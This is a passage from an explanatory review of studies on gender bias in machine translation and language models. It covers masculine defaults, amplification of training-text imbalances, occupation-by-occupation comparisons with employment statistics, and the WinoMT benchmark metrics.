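The researchers used sentences from the system's training text. Because that text included the correct translations, they expected less distortion than in translations of new text.

| English noun | Spanish forms | Feminine in training text | Feminine in output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | maestra / maestro | 11% | 5% |
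| Bartender | camarera / camarero | 12% | 3% |
| Cook | cocinera / cocinero | 21% | 14% |
| Choreographer | coreógrafa / coreógrafo | 27% | 21% |
| Hairdresser | peluquera / peluquero | 29% | 31% |
| Nurse | enfermera / enfermero | 63% | 68% |

The masculine was more common in the training text for 86 of the 88 pairs. In the output, the more common gender's share rose for all but three pairs, and those three exceptions were small. "Nurse" shifted toward the feminine, as one would expect if the system amplifies whichever form is more common, not the masculine in particular. Some of the larger changes are unreliable. For example, the feminine "conservadora" for "curator" fell from 18 percent in the training text to zero in the output, but the output contained only 16 uses of the noun in either form.

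A similar shift occurred in a choice unrelated to gender, between "maestro" and "profesor" as Spanish translations of "teacher". In a sample of 1,000 training sentences, 598 used a form of "maestro" and 402 a form of "profesor". In the output, the counts were 623 and 366. Ondoño-Soler and Forcada treat the change in gender as one case of a wider loss of variety.

But the amplification here is much weaker than in the doctor example, where the output was "he" a thousand times out of a thousand. OPUS-MT still wrote "coreógrafa" 212 times, compared with 270 in the training text. If none of the sentences had contained a gender cue and the system had always chosen the likelier form, that number would have been close to zero. Many of the sentences with a female choreographer probably had a cue, such as "she" or a woman's name. The system may also have memorised some of them.

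To test how often cues were missing, the researchers took 49 sentence pairs about nurses, engineers, scientists, researchers and lawyers, reversed the gender of the Spanish noun, and asked 16 translators and translation students whether the new version could be right in some context. At least half accepted it for 39 of the 49 sentences. All 16 accepted it for only six, and agreement among them was low. The test supports the idea that systems often have to guess gender because they translate one sentence at a time, but it doesn't measure how much of the amplification this guessing causes.

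### The fate of "présidente"

*Machine Translationese* (Vanmassenhove, Shterionov and Gwilliam, 2021) gives the counts behind the "président" example, in which three systems translated the text they were trained on, about 1.5 million English–French sentence pairs from Europarl. The systems were a statistical model, an LSTM (an older type of neural network) and a Transformer (the design on which today's language models build).

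| French form | Training text | Statistical | LSTM | Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| président (masculine singular) | 93,774 | 99,367 | 95,272 | 92,946 |
| présidents (masculine plural) | 2,029 | 2,019 | 2,039 | 1,952 |
| présidente (feminine singular) | 1,490 | 496 | 291 | 617 |
| présidentes (feminine plural) | 8 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The feminine forms fell from 1.5 percent of the total to between 0.3 and 0.6 percent. The masculine plural hardly changed, although it was almost as rare as the feminine singular, so rarity alone can't explain the loss. English marks the plural with an "s", which gave the systems a cue for "présidents", but "president" is the same for a man and a woman.

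Some of the lost feminines may be another kind of error, a failure to use a gender cue in the source. Speeches in the European Parliament, for example, often address the chair as "Madam President", which a system may still translate with "président". A surplus of masculine forms in the text makes such failures more likely to produce a masculine form than a feminine one.

The word is an extreme example, but the researchers found the same loss of variety on all nine of their general measures of vocabulary and word forms. The loss was greater in French and Spanish than in English. The Transformer lost the least variety on most measures, so the size of the effect depends on the system's design as well as on the text.

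The two studies give the third claim good support for translation out of English. In three types of system, training text with more masculine than feminine forms led to output with an even larger share of masculine forms. Neither study changed the ratio in the training text and retrained the system, so they don't show how a different ratio would affect the output. They also don't cover the choice of "he" or "she" for a genderless pronoun.

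### What newer models add

The amplification studies date from 2020 to 2022. Outsiders can't repeat them on newer models such as GPT-5 or Claude because they don't have the training text, so they have to compare the models' output with something else.

Using employment statistics, Murillo and colleagues concluded that the translations from Basque reflect differences between occupations only to a limited extent. They attribute the surplus of masculine job nouns to the higher frequency of masculine forms in the training data and their role there as the grammatical default. The higher frequency fits the mechanism described above, but the test can't separate the two explanations without counts from the training text.

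Manna and colleagues also tested the two earlier stages of TowerInstruct: Llama 2, and TowerBase, which had further training but no instruction tuning. Without a gender cue, Llama 2 made 85 percent of occupation nouns masculine, TowerBase 86 percent and TowerInstruct 75 percent. Some choices were completely fixed in the two untuned models, which never translated "mechanic" as the feminine "la meccanica", even when the sentence contained "she".

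The fall from 86 to 75 percent came from a comparatively short final stage of training, after the model had learned from a huge amount of text. The researchers don't know which part of that stage was responsible. Still, the balance of the original text alone can't determine how strong the default is.

Models depart even further from the text when they write stories. Gadhia and colleagues had the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3 write 9,600 stories about workers whose gender the prompt left open, sampling at temperatures from 0.2 to 1. Except in the most male-dominated jobs, the model made a larger share of the workers women than US employment statistics show. The base model already leaned this way before instruction tuning, and each later stage of training increased the odds of a female character, to 2.3, 2.8 and finally 3.1 times those of the base model.

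This fits poorly with the third claim. Most mentions of these occupations in the instruction-tuning text were male, yet tuning on it led to more female characters. The researchers say the small surplus of female words in that text can't explain the change either. But Gadhia and colleagues cite work by Thaler and colleagues, who found that an earlier model, OLMo-7B, amplified the gender imbalances in Dolma. The stories may also be a poor guide to translation, since a writer inventing a character has more freedom than a translator. Rescigno and colleagues and Manna and colleagues found strong masculine defaults in translations by language models. Still, an imbalance in text evidently doesn't lead to male output in every task.

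### Do translations put more "he" on the web?

Zou and Schiebinger described a feedback loop in which translations with extra "he"s add to the web's male skew. Gendered Innovations describes the same loop in its account of machine learning and warns that it could reverse progress toward gender-equal language, but gives no measurement of the effect.

The loop works only if people publish machine translations without correcting the pronouns. Vanmassenhove and colleagues note that Google has said its service translates more than 100 billion words a day, but a translation that nobody publishes adds nothing to the web. The published translations also have to contain a higher proportion of "he" than the rest of the web, and developers have to train later systems on them.

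Some evidence supports the last condition. While checking the training text of OPUS-MT, Ondoño-Soler and Forcada found a garbled Spanish advertisement for defamation lawyers in Wisconsin that seemed to be a machine translation. The text contained many similar advertisements. Developers can filter out some of these translations.

The effect on the overall ratio could be small. In an invented example, web text has 1.8 "he"s for every "she", so "he" makes up 64 percent of the two pronouns. If machine translations are added until they supply a tenth of all the pronouns, and 80 percent of theirs are "he", the overall share of "he" rises to 66 percent, a ratio of about 1.9. If k rises by the same amount, the threshold also moves from 64 to 66 percent. The system already wrote "he" for occupations below the old threshold, so only those with a female share between 64 and 66 percent switch from "she"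 to "he".

The loop would also reinforce "she" wherever decoding tends to produce it. If a system translates every nurse of unknown gender as "she", its published translations add more uses of "she" near "nurse" to the web. This would probably divide occupations more sharply by gender and somewhat increase the use of "he" overall.

Nobody appears to have measured the whole loop, in which machine translations enter the web text used to train later systems. Vanmassenhove and colleagues measured the step from training text to output and left the long-term effect on language as an open question. A proper test would identify the machine translations in web crawls from different years, count the pronouns with and without them, and train a system on each version.

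Such a test would now need to include text that language models write from scratch, which may be skewed toward women instead. *More Women, Same Stereotypes* (2025) examined 7,950 stories from each of ten models, covering 106 occupations. All ten models wrote about fewer men than expected from US employment statistics. In 35 of the occupations, at least 80 percent of the characters were women, while only five had a male majority that large.

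## What translators do with occupations held mostly by women

Translation systems use "he" or the masculine form of a job title for many occupations held mostly by women, including some where women outnumber men by more than nine to one. The surplus of male words in text is too small to explain the most extreme cases, and it can't explain why the same systems sometimes use "she" for jobs done almost entirely by men. The fourth claim therefore fails if it relies on one overall ratio of male to female words, but a version of it may hold if writers use male words at different rates for different occupations.

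### Google Translate in 2018

In the best-known test, Prates and colleagues took 1,019 job titles from the US Bureau of Labor Statistics and put each into a sentence like the Hungarian "ő egy mérnök" (he or she is an engineer) in twelve languages. They translated the roughly 12,200 sentences into English with Google Translate and used a program to look for the pronoun. They ran the test in April 2018, before Google introduced paired translations, so each sentence got only one translation.

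"He" appeared in 58.9 percent of the translations, "she" in 11.8 percent and a neutral pronoun in 15.9 percent. The program found no pronoun in the rest. The table covers ten of the 22 occupation categories. Its last column leaves out translations where the pronoun was neutral or the program found none.

| Category | Women among US workers | "He" | "She" | "She" as a share of "he" and "she" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
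| Healthcare support | 87% | 44% | 25% | 36% |
| Personal care and service | 76% | 50% | 19% | 28% |
| Healthcare practitioners | 75% | 52% | 23% | 30% |
| Education and libraries | 73% | 53% | 23% | 31% |
| Office support | 72% | 59% | 11% | 16% |
| Business and finance | 54% | 68% | 7% | 9% |
| Production | 29% | 51% | 14% | 22% |
| Architecture and engineering | 16% | 73% | 2% | 3% |
| Installation and repair | 4% | 58% | 5% | 8% |
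| Construction and extraction | 3% | 62% | 9% | 12% |

Healthcare support is the hardest case to explain by web text. Its 16 job titles in twelve languages produced 84 translations with "he" and 48 with "she", although seven in eight of the workers are women. If writers mention each man twice as often as each woman (k = 2), "she" should be more likely than "he" wherever women hold more than two thirds of the jobs. Women exceed that share in all of the top five categories, but "he" is still more common than "she" in every one.

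Prates and colleagues report no correlation between the proportion of women in a job and the proportion of translations with "she". But across all 22 categories in their own figures, the share of women and the last column of the table have a correlation of about 0.73, where 1 is a perfect correlation. The link may be much weaker for individual jobs. Still, Google Translate evidently treated care work and engineering differently, even though it wrote "he" more often for both.

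### Too little "she" for carers, too much for builders

A general surplus of male words (a k above 1) should make the share of "she" lower than the share of women in every line of work. It is much lower in healthcare support but higher in construction and extraction, where women are 3 percent of the workers and "she" is 12 percent of the gendered pronouns. Installation and repair also has a higher share of "she" than of women, but the difference is smaller.

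One can work out the k that each category would need, as with the managers in the web news:

k = ("he" ÷ "she" in the translations) ÷ (men ÷ women in the workforce)

For healthcare support, the ratio of male to female translations divided by the ratio of men to women in the occupation is (43.75 ÷ 25) ÷ (12.9 ÷ 87.1), or about 12. For construction, it is (61.9 ÷ 8.6) ÷ (97 ÷ 3), or about 0.2. If web text explained both results, writers would have to mention each male healthcare worker about twelve times as often as each female one, but each female builder four or five times as often as each male one. The counts of web text don't suggest such a pattern.

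This calculation assumes that the translations copy the proportions in the text. If the system instead always picks the more likely pronoun, the construction figure is even harder to explain, because "she" should never appear for trades that are 97 percent male.

About 70 of the 816 construction sentences were translated with "she", and Prates and colleagues don't list them. A plausible reason for these translations is that many of the job titles are obscure. If the Malay or Swahili for "pile-driver operator" was rare or absent in a system's training text, small details of wording might determine the pronoun, as the capital letter did in Hungarian. This would raise the share of "she" in men's jobs and lower it in women's jobs, so the share of "she" would differ less between job categories than the share of women workers does.

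Accidents can't fully explain the results, though. Business and financial occupations, where women are a slight majority, got "she" less often than construction did, and engineers got it least of all. A stereotype about technical and well-paid work would fit both results better than either the makeup of the workforce or a general surplus of "he".

### One target language, twelve results

All the sentences were translated into English, so the ratio of "he" to "she" in English text was the same for each. The results still varied widely with the source language.

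| Source language | "He" | "She" | Neutral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finnish | 57% | 34% | 0% |
| Hungarian | 58% | 34% | 0% |
| Estonian | 72% | 17% | under 1% |
| Bengali | 38% | 17% | 26% |
| Swahili | 77% | 14% | 0% |
| Armenian | 82% | 10% | under 1% |
| Chinese | 52% | 6% | 24% |
| Malay | 88% | 4% | 0% |
| Turkish | 63% | 3% | 19% |
| Yoruba | 48% | 1% | 38% |
| Basque | 5% | under 1% | 59% |
| Japanese | 67% | 0% | 24% |

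Some of this comes from the wording of the source sentences. The Japanese sentences use a phrase that means "that person", and the Basque ones have no pronoun, which probably explains why "he" and "she" are both so rare in translations from those languages. But translations from Finnish and Malay each had a gendered pronoun more than 90 percent of the time, and "she" made up 38 percent of those pronouns from Finnish and 4 percent from Malay. For healthcare jobs, "she" was significantly more common than "he" in translations from Finnish and Hungarian. There was no significant difference in translations from Estonian, and "he" was significantly more common in those from the other nine languages.

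A count of pronouns on English web pages can't by itself explain which pronouns Google Translate chose for a nurse or a care assistant. The explanation from text could still hold, because each language has its own parallel text. If people who translated Finnish into English wrote "she" more often than people who translated Malay, the system would have learned to do the same. That is quite possible, but the explanation would then depend on a particular set of translations rather than the web as a whole, and no one has published counts of how translators rendered the Finnish "hän" or the Malay "dia".

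DeepL shows similar differences. Barclay and Sami, in *Investigating Markers and Drivers of Gender Bias in Machine Translations*, used 56 English sentences about a woman doing software engineering tasks, such as "As a software engineer, she performs support tasks". DeepL translated each one into a genderless language and back again, 100 times per language. That gave 5,600 results for each language:

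- Through Indonesian, 5,595 came back with "he" and one with "she".
- Through Finnish, 4,540 came back with "he" and three with "she".
- Through Estonian, 3,030 came back with "he" and 186 with "she". Most of the others had "he/she" or "he or she".
- Through Hungarian and Turkish, most came back with no pronoun or with "you".

This result shows that the source language matters in a second translation service too, but it doesn't test the fourth claim because software engineering is mostly done by men. The languages also rank differently in the two services. Finnish produced the most "she"s in Google Translate and almost none in DeepL. Barclay and Sami warn that some of the "he"s could be generic, although a generic pronoun is unlikely in a sentence about what one engineer does.

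### Weak points in the 2018 data

The employment figures are American, while the sentences are in languages spoken mostly elsewhere. The Bureau of Labor Statistics gives no figure for occupations with fewer than 50,000 workers, so Prates and colleagues assigned those occupations the average of their category. Comparing categories is also a problem, because the share of women is a percentage of workers, while the share of "she" is a percentage of job titles. A few very large occupations can make a category 87 percent female even if some of its smaller occupations are fairly mixed.

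The program also failed to find a pronoun in 13 percent of the translations overall and 36 percent of those from Basque. If those translations differ from the rest, the percentages are inaccurate.

Some of the source words contain a gender cue. The Hungarian "ápolónő" means a female nurse, since "nő" means "woman", so Google Translate was correct to render "ő egy ápolónő" as "she's a nurse". The article nevertheless uses this sentence as an example of a gender-neutral one. Feminine titles like this inflate the count of "she", so the male default for truly neutral titles may have been stronger than the figures suggest.

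The article also has some careless inconsistencies in its numbers. It gives the share of women across all the occupations as 41.3 percent in one place and 35.9 percent in another, and it dates the experiments to both April and August 2018. These errors make the finer comparisons between categories less secure, but they don't affect the main result, because "he" was five times as common as "she" and no plausible correction would close that gap.

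### A cleaner test in Hungarian

The Google Translate test by Farkas and Németh avoids several of these problems. They removed Hungarian titles that reveal gender, along with religious occupations, which left 742 jobs. They then compared the translations with both the Hungarian census and US statistics. In April 2020, Google Translate used "he" for 79 percent of the jobs and "she" for 21 percent. In the 2018 test, the share for "she" in Hungarian was 34 percent. Removing feminine titles may account for part of that drop, but the lists of jobs differ and Google may have changed its system in between.

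| Result | By Hungarian statistics | By US statistics |
|---|---|---|
| "He" for occupations held mostly by women | 67% | 73% |
| "She" for occupations held mostly by men | 14% | 22% |

The system used "she" for 33 percent of occupations held mostly by women and 14 percent of those held mostly by men, according to the Hungarian figures. The gap was much smaller with the American figures, at 27 and 22 percent. American statistics can therefore make a system look less sensitive to the occupation than it is, so the 2018 results should be read with caution. The comparison isn't exact, because the US data covered only 239 categories of occupation and the Hungarian data covered 485.

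By Hungarian statistics, the building industry had the highest average bias score of 18 sectors because jobs held mostly by men were translated with "she". The score exaggerates such cases because it divides by the unavoidable error, which is only 1 point in a trade with 1 percent women, so a single "she" there scores 98. Even so, a general surplus of "he" in web text shouldn't produce any "she" in these trades.

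Farkas and Németh themselves state the fourth claim as a hypothesis, and cite Schiebinger's column, among other work, for the surplus of male words online. They add that real translation algorithms are more complicated than this. The claim fits the first row of the table but not the second.

Farkas and Németh also added "good", "very good", "bad" or "very bad" before each job title. The share of "she" fell from 21 percent to 16 percent with "good", 10 percent with "bad" and 9 percent with "very bad". With one exception, every pronoun that changed went from "she" to "he". These results are also hard to explain by the job and the overall ratio alone. Farkas and Németh suggest that more complex sentences make "he" more likely, but they didn't test this. Another possible explanation is that phrases such as "a very bad accountant" are rare in the training text, so the system has less specific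 evidence and defaults to "he".

### Which jobs get "she"

When Google announced its paired translations in December 2018, it said, in a passage Prates and colleagues quote, that Google Translate learns from hundreds of millions of translated examples from the web and had "inadvertently replicated gender biases that already existed". For example, it gave masculine translations for "strong" and "doctor" and feminine ones for "nurse" and "beautiful". Google was attributing the bias to how often each word appears with masculine or feminine forms in web text, and did not mention "he" being more common overall.

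"Nurse" is the most reliable case, as with the Finnish nurse in DeepL and Google Translate. The fullest list of such jobs comes from *ChatGPT Perpetuates Gender Bias in Machine Translation and Ignores Non-Gendered Pronouns* (2023), which tested ChatGPT on Bengali sentences about 50 occupations over ten days:

- 29 occupations always got "he", among them doctor, engineer, plumber and programmer.
- Eleven always got "she", among them nurse, therapist, hairdresser, assistant and aide.
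- Six always got "he/she": lawyer, administrator, officer, specialist, hygienist and paralegal.
- Four varied from day to day: janitor, chef, nutritionist and salesperson.

The threshold predicts "she" for workers such as hairdressers, assistants and aides, so ChatGPT did better here than Google Translate had five years earlier. However, the list of jobs is short, and the study covers a version of ChatGPT that is now several generations old. Newer pronoun tests, such as Zahraei and Emami's, mostly concern which of two people a pronoun refers to, so they provide little evidence about individual jobs.

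The wording of a job title may matter more than who holds the job. *ProText* (2026) tested language models on English texts, without translation. The models added "she" for nurses and "he" for doctors when the original had no gendered pronoun. One model referred to a social worker as "her" and even "lady". But for neutral terms such as "healthcare worker", the models assumed a man more often than a woman. A nurse is a healthcare worker, and most US healthcare workers are women, so the difference can't come from who does the work. It has to come from how people use the two terms, or from a general male default that applies when a term has no strong gender association.

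### French secretaries and Greek nurses

In *Assumed Identities*, Menis Mastromichalakis, Filandrianos and colleagues (2025) cover the widest range of jobs of any study of translation out of English. They wanted texts that mention a worker without revealing the person's gender for each of the 436 occupations in the international classification of jobs. They first searched more than 250,000 real texts but found suitable ones for only 43 occupations. They then had the language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet write 9,805 short stories, news reports, statements, conversations and presentations, and specialists in gender studies and sociology checked them.

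Six systems, including Google Translate and Claude, translated the texts into French and Greek. Claude then labelled the gender of each job title in the translations, a task it had done with more than 98 percent accuracy in a trial. Of the French translations that had a clear gender, Google Translate used the masculine in 96 percent and Claude in about 94 percent.

The researchers also sorted some of the jobs by stereotype, using ratings that an American psychologist collected in 1975. The table gives the masculine share in French for each group, converted from their bias scores.

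| System | Jobs seen as masculine | Jobs seen as neutral | Jobs seen as feminine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google Translate | 98% | 98% | 55% |
| Claude 3.5 | 98% | 93% | 39% |
| NLLB, larger model | 90% | 84% | 41% |
| M2M100 | 98% | 99% | 71% |

Every system used mostly feminine forms for nurses, midwives and cleaning supervisors in both languages. At first sight, a general surplus of masculine forms would explain this pattern, since it would make neutral jobs come out masculine and leave only jobs strongly linked to women feminine.

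But translation systems still use the masculine for some jobs held mostly by women. More than 90 percent of administrative and specialised secretaries in France were women in 2023, yet most of the systems made them masculine in French over 80 percent of the time. A surplus of masculine forms could explain this on its own only if French writers used the masculine more than nine times as often per man as the feminine per woman. Google Translate used the feminine for "a secretary" in a Greek example from the same article, so the result may depend on the language or the exact job title.

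The texts about an occupation differed in style and content, but this rarely changed the gender in the translation. On average, the systems gave 374 of the 436 occupations the same gender in more than 80 percent of translations, and 293 of them the same gender in all translations. Only about 30 had a roughly even mix. One would expect this consistency when decoding keeps picking the likelier form.

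The strength of the default also varied between systems that probably learned from much the same text. Two of the six systems come from Meta's NLLB project. The smaller one used the masculine in 96 percent of its French translations and the larger one in 83 percent. Differences in the text can hardly explain that gap, so the model's size or training method must matter too. Menis Mastromichalakis and colleagues similarly argue that even data that matched the workforce perfectly could produce rigid links between jobs and genders, though they think the training data probably contain a masculine default because people write that way.

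### Stereotypes or statistics

The 1975 ratings predicted the translations slightly better than present-day employment did. For Claude's French translations, the correlation was 0.69 with the ratings and 0.63 with the share of women in each job. For Google Translate, the correlations were 0.42 and 0.36. The ratings matched or beat employment for every system in both languages, although the margins are small and the comparison covers only 59 groups of jobs.

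Farkas and Németh found the same thing with a more suitable survey. They asked a representative sample of 1,000 Hungarian adults how masculine or feminine 100 occupations seemed, with 200 people rating each job. Google Translate's pronoun differed from the majority view for 20 of the jobs, but from the census for 30. For 17 of those 20, most respondents saw the job as feminine and Google Translate wrote "he". It used "he" for half of the jobs seen as feminine and "she" for under 5 percent of those seen as masculine.

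This is compatible with an explanation from text. People write from their impressions of a job, which can be decades out of date, so we would expect text to match surveys of those impressions more closely than census data. But even when translations are judged against people's impressions, the errors heavily favor "he", so stereotypes alone don't explain the male default.

### When both jobs are in one sentence

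Recent results for Portuguese look more favourable to women at first. *Gender Bias Evaluation in English-Portuguese Automated Translation Outputs* (Xu and Mendes, 2026) used 120 English sentences such as "The mechanic gave the clerk a present because she won the lottery". "She" is meant to be the mechanic, and the clerk's gender is unspecified, but Portuguese requires a gender for both. The table shows which gender the translations gave the person without a gender cue.

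| System | Female-stereotyped jobs made feminine | Male-stereotyped jobs made masculine |
|---|---|---|
| Google Translate | 46 of 60 | 60 of 60 |
| DeepL | 40 of 60 | 59 of 60 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 38 of 60 | 53 of 60 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 41 of 60 | 46 of 60 |

The systems made 46 of 60 clerks, nurses, cashiers and the like feminine, which a system that simply preferred the masculine would not have done. However, the table may overstate how often these systems choose the feminine without any cue. Every pronoun goes against the stereotype, so when a sentence leaves the clerk's gender open, it also contains a "she" that refers to the mechanic. A system that wrongly attached the "she" to the clerk would also produce a feminine clerk.

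The list of female-stereotyped jobs is also based on opinion rather than employment figures. It includes accountant, auditor and writer along with nurse and secretary. Xu and Mendes don't say which of the jobs were translated as masculine, and they call their sample preliminary.

All the people whose gender the pronoun reveals have jobs that go against the stereotype, so stereotypes should cause about as many errors for the men as for the women. But the odds of a correct translation for a woman were only about a fifth of those for a man. That gap suggests a bias toward the masculine in addition to the stereotypes, although ChatGPT-4o's translations leaned slightly toward the feminine.

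### Housekeepers and nurses in Basque

The Basque benchmark by Murillo and colleagues measures the gap between the translations and local employment with a score called GRAPE, which Menis Mastromichalakis and colleagues devised:

GRAPE = (share of a gender in the translations − its share among workers) ÷ its share among workers

A score of 0 means that the translations match the workforce, and a score of 1 means that the gender appears twice as often in the translations as in the workforce. For housekeepers, 3.5 percent of whom are men, the masculine score in Spanish was 23.4, so about 85 percent of the translations were masculine (3.5 × (1 + 23.4)). The table shows the same calculation for three more jobs, along with the k at which the masculine would become the more likely form.

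| Occupation | Women among workers | Masculine in Spanish, average of all systems | k needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Housekeeper | 96.5% | 85% | 28 |
| Tailor | 92.7% | 98% | 13 |
| Receptionist | 89.3% | 93% | 8 |
| Hairdresser | 86.2% | 95% | 6 |

These figures are approximate, since the published score for cashiers, another job translated as masculine, is slightly higher than the formula allows. The results for French are nearly identical. Derner and colleagues counted four masculine words per feminine word in Spanish text, but even that ratio would favor the masculine only for jobs with fewer than 80 percent women, and all of these jobs have more.

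Nurse was the only occupation that several systems consistently made feminine. Its feminine score in Spanish was 0.18, so the feminine form appeared at a rate 18 percent above women's share of nursing jobs. Since that rate can't exceed 100 percent, women can hold at most about 85 percent of those jobs (100 ÷ 1.18). Every job in the table has a higher share of women, yet each was translated as masculine. Because women make up a larger share of hairdressers than of nurses, no single value of k can make nurses feminine and hairdressers masculine.

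The systems differed in how closely their translations matched the workforce. In Spanish, GPT-5 had the highest correlation with the employment figures, at 0.49, followed by an NLLB model at 0.44. Google Translate reached 0.39 and Claude Sonnet 4 only 0.19. GPT-5 was also among the best systems on housekeepers, while Claude Sonnet 4 was among the worst.

Further training on Basque raised the correlation from 0.22 for the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 to 0.41 for Latxa, a version of the same model adapted to Basque. More text in a genderless language would hardly change a model's balance of masculine and feminine forms, so the more likely reason is that Latxa interprets Basque job titles more accurately and can connect them with what it has learned about the jobs in other languages.

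Counts for each word fit the contrast between nurses and hairdressers much better than the overall ratio does. In the English–Spanish training text that Ondoño-Soler and Forcada examined, mentions of nurses were mostly feminine, but only 29 percent of mentions of hairdressers were. Compared with the Basque workforce, that gives a k of about 15 for hairdressers, more than enough to make the masculine form more likely. The comparison is rough, because that text trained a different system and doesn't come from the Basque Country. Some of the masculine forms are also probably generic, as in "los peluqueros" for the whole trade, so the 15 reflects Spanish grammar as well as how often people write about men.

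## Do models follow the counts of each word or a general preference for the masculine?

Translation models appear to follow both the counts of each word and a general preference for the masculine. They learn how often a particular noun is masculine or feminine, which would explain why nurses and hairdressers are translated differently into Spanish, but they also seem to learn that masculine forms are more likely in general. The two are hard to separate because they usually lead to the same translation. In the English–Spanish training text that Ondoño-Soler and Forcada counted, the masculine was more common for 86 of 88 occupation nouns, so a model that chose the more common gender for each noun would differ from one that always chose the masculine on only two of them.

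The distinction still matters for the explanation from web text. If a noun is feminine in 60 percent of its uses, but models translate it as masculine when the source gives no gender cue, the cause must be something broader than the noun's own count, such as the surplus of masculine forms in the text as a whole.

### The WinoMT test

*Evaluating Gender Bias in Machine Translation* (Stanovsky, Smith and Zettlemoyer, 2019) introduced WinoMT, the test behind most of the evidence on this question. It combines two older tests into 3,888 English sentences, each with two people and a pronoun that refers to one of them. In "The janitor does not like the baker because she always messes up the kitchen", the baker is a woman, so the Spanish should have "la panadera". Google Translate wrote "el panadero", a male baker, but still used "ella" (she) later in the sentence.

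The pronoun is masculine in 1,826 sentences, feminine in 1,822 and "they" in the other 240. The set balances stereotyped roles, such as a female nurse, against counter-stereotyped ones, such as a male receptionist. US employment statistics determine which roles count as stereotyped.

Scoring is automatic. One program finds the word in the translation that corresponds to the English occupation, and another works out its gender. Native speakers who checked samples agreed with the programs 87 percent of the time on average, almost as often as they agreed with each other (90 percent). The test then gives two gaps:

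ΔG = F1 for men − F1 for women

ΔS = F1 for stereotyped roles − F1 for counter-stereotyped roles

F1 is a form of accuracy that penalises both missed cases and false ones. For women, it combines recall, the share of the women whom the system translates as feminine, with precision, the share of its feminine translations that refer to women:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

A perfect system would score zero on both gaps, ΔS and ΔG. Stanovsky and colleagues tested four commercial systems in up to eight languages, for 31 combinations of system and language. ΔS was above zero in all 31, and ΔG was above zero in all but Microsoft Translator's German, where it was zero.

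The researchers also added "pretty" before the women's occupations and "handsome" before the men's. Google Translate's accuracy rose from 53 to 64 percent in Spanish, from 38 to 49 percent in Russian and from 38 to 43 percent in Ukrainian. "The pretty baker" became "la panadera". The pronoun already showed that the baker was a woman, so "pretty" probably helped only because of its association with women. This is good evidence that the associations of particular words affect the choice of gender and can partly cancel each other out.

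### What the two gaps can't separate

In extreme cases, ΔG detects a general preference for the masculine and ΔS detects stereotyping. A system that always used the masculine would get every man right and every woman wrong. Men make up half of both the stereotyped and the counter-stereotyped roles, so it would get half of each right and show no stereotype gap. A system that always followed the stereotype would get all the stereotyped roles right and all the counter-stereotyped roles wrong, but would do equally well for men and women.

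Real systems do both, and a strong general preference can hide the stereotypes. Saunders and Byrne (2020), in *Reducing Gender Bias in Neural Machine Translation as a Domain Adaptation Problem*, trained an English–Spanish system that produced over six masculine translations for every feminine one. Its ΔG was 36.7, but its ΔS was 2.0. The system wrote so few feminine forms that stereotypes had little chance to show, so the low ΔS doesn't mean it had learned few of them.

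The 2019 results have the same pattern. Across all 31 combinations, the correlation between the two gaps is about −0.7, so systems with a large ΔG tended to have a small ΔS. The table gives some examples.

| System and target language | ΔG | ΔS |
|---|---|---|
| SYSTRAN, Arabic | 49.4 | 5.3 |
| Google Translate, Ukrainian | 43.6 | 10.8 |
| Google Translate, Spanish | 23.4 | 21.3 |
| Amazon Translate, Hebrew | 10.3 | 47.3 |
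| Google Translate, French | 6.4 | 26.7 |
| Microsoft Translator, German | 0.0 | 30.2 |

A more important limitation of WinoMT for studying the male default is that nearly all its sentences contain a gender cue, so the gaps measure errors made when the source shows the person's gender. A system could use every pronoun correctly, score zero on both gaps and still choose the masculine whenever the source had no pronoun.

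Staliūnaitė, Cheng and Vlachos (2025) found in *Uncertainty Quantification for Evaluating Machine Translation Bias* that a model's accuracy when a sentence indicates gender is a poor guide to its behaviour when the sentence doesn't. They sampled 128 translations of each sentence from a model's probabilities and measured how much the translations varied. When the pronoun "they" leaves the gender open, an unbiased model should produce a mixture of masculine and feminine forms, but models that were accurate with "he" or "she" didn't necessarily do so.

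Some of ΔG comes from the target language. According to Stanovsky and colleagues, the Spanish "sastre" (tailor) and the French "soldat" (soldier) have no feminine form, so a correct translation of "tailor" counts as an error when the tailor is a woman. Russian has a feminine word for "doctor", but Staliūnaitė and colleagues note that it is considered rude and that speakers use the masculine even for a doctor they know is a woman.

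Language models haven't always done better on WinoMT than older systems. In *A Tale of Pronouns*, Attanasio, Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues (2023) measured a ΔG of 23.1 for GPT-3.5 in Spanish, about the same as Google Translate's in 2019, and a ΔS of 48.5, more than twice Google Translate's. GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, did much better in a version of the test with German source sentences. *Are All Spanish Doctors Male?* reports that it was the most accurate of the six systems in every target language. Accuracy ranged from 37.0 to 95.8 percent across systems and languages, even though German nouns usually show a person's gender themselves, which should make it harder to miss.

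### Changing only the pronoun

Splitting the results for men and women by type of job makes the two gaps easier to interpret. Manna, Alishahi and colleagues (2025), in *Are We Paying Attention to Her?*, did this for three systems that translate WinoMT into Italian. They also paired sentences that differ only in the pronoun, such as "The analyst consulted with the librarian because she knows a lot about books" and the same sentence with "he". A pair counts as correct only if the librarian is "la bibliotecaria" in the "she" sentence and "il bibliotecario" in the "he" sentence, so a system that ignores the pronoun can get at most one sentence of each pair right.

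In 2026 Manna and colleagues repeated the test with Llama 2 and the two Tower models built on it. The table combines both sets of results. "Men's jobs" and "women's jobs" are those that US statistics link with men and women, respectively.

| System | Men's jobs, "he" | Men's jobs, "she" | Women's jobs, "she" | Women's jobs, "he" | Both sentences of a pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPUS-MT | 77% | 9% | 34% | 59% | 6% |
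| NLLB-200 | 87% | 24% | 63% | 70% | 30% |
| mBART | 92% | 36% | 61% | 72% | 38% |
| Llama 2 | 90% | 10% | 40% | 70% | 13% |
| TowerBase | 89% | 8% | 42% | 65% | 12% |
| TowerInstruct | 87% | 41% | 65% | 58% | 37% |

A system that ignored the pronoun and followed stereotypes would score 100, 0, 100 and 0 percent in the first four columns. One that always wrote the masculine would score 100, 0, 0 and 100. OPUS-MT, Llama 2 and TowerBase are closer to the second pattern. In women's jobs, all of the six systems except TowerInstruct translated men correctly more often than women, which stereotypes alone can't explain.

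The accuracy figures are somewhat too low because the scoring counts a noun as wrong when the software can't detect its gender. This happened in 9 to 13 percent of the translations by the three language models. These failures affect the comparison between men and women only if they are more common for one than the other.

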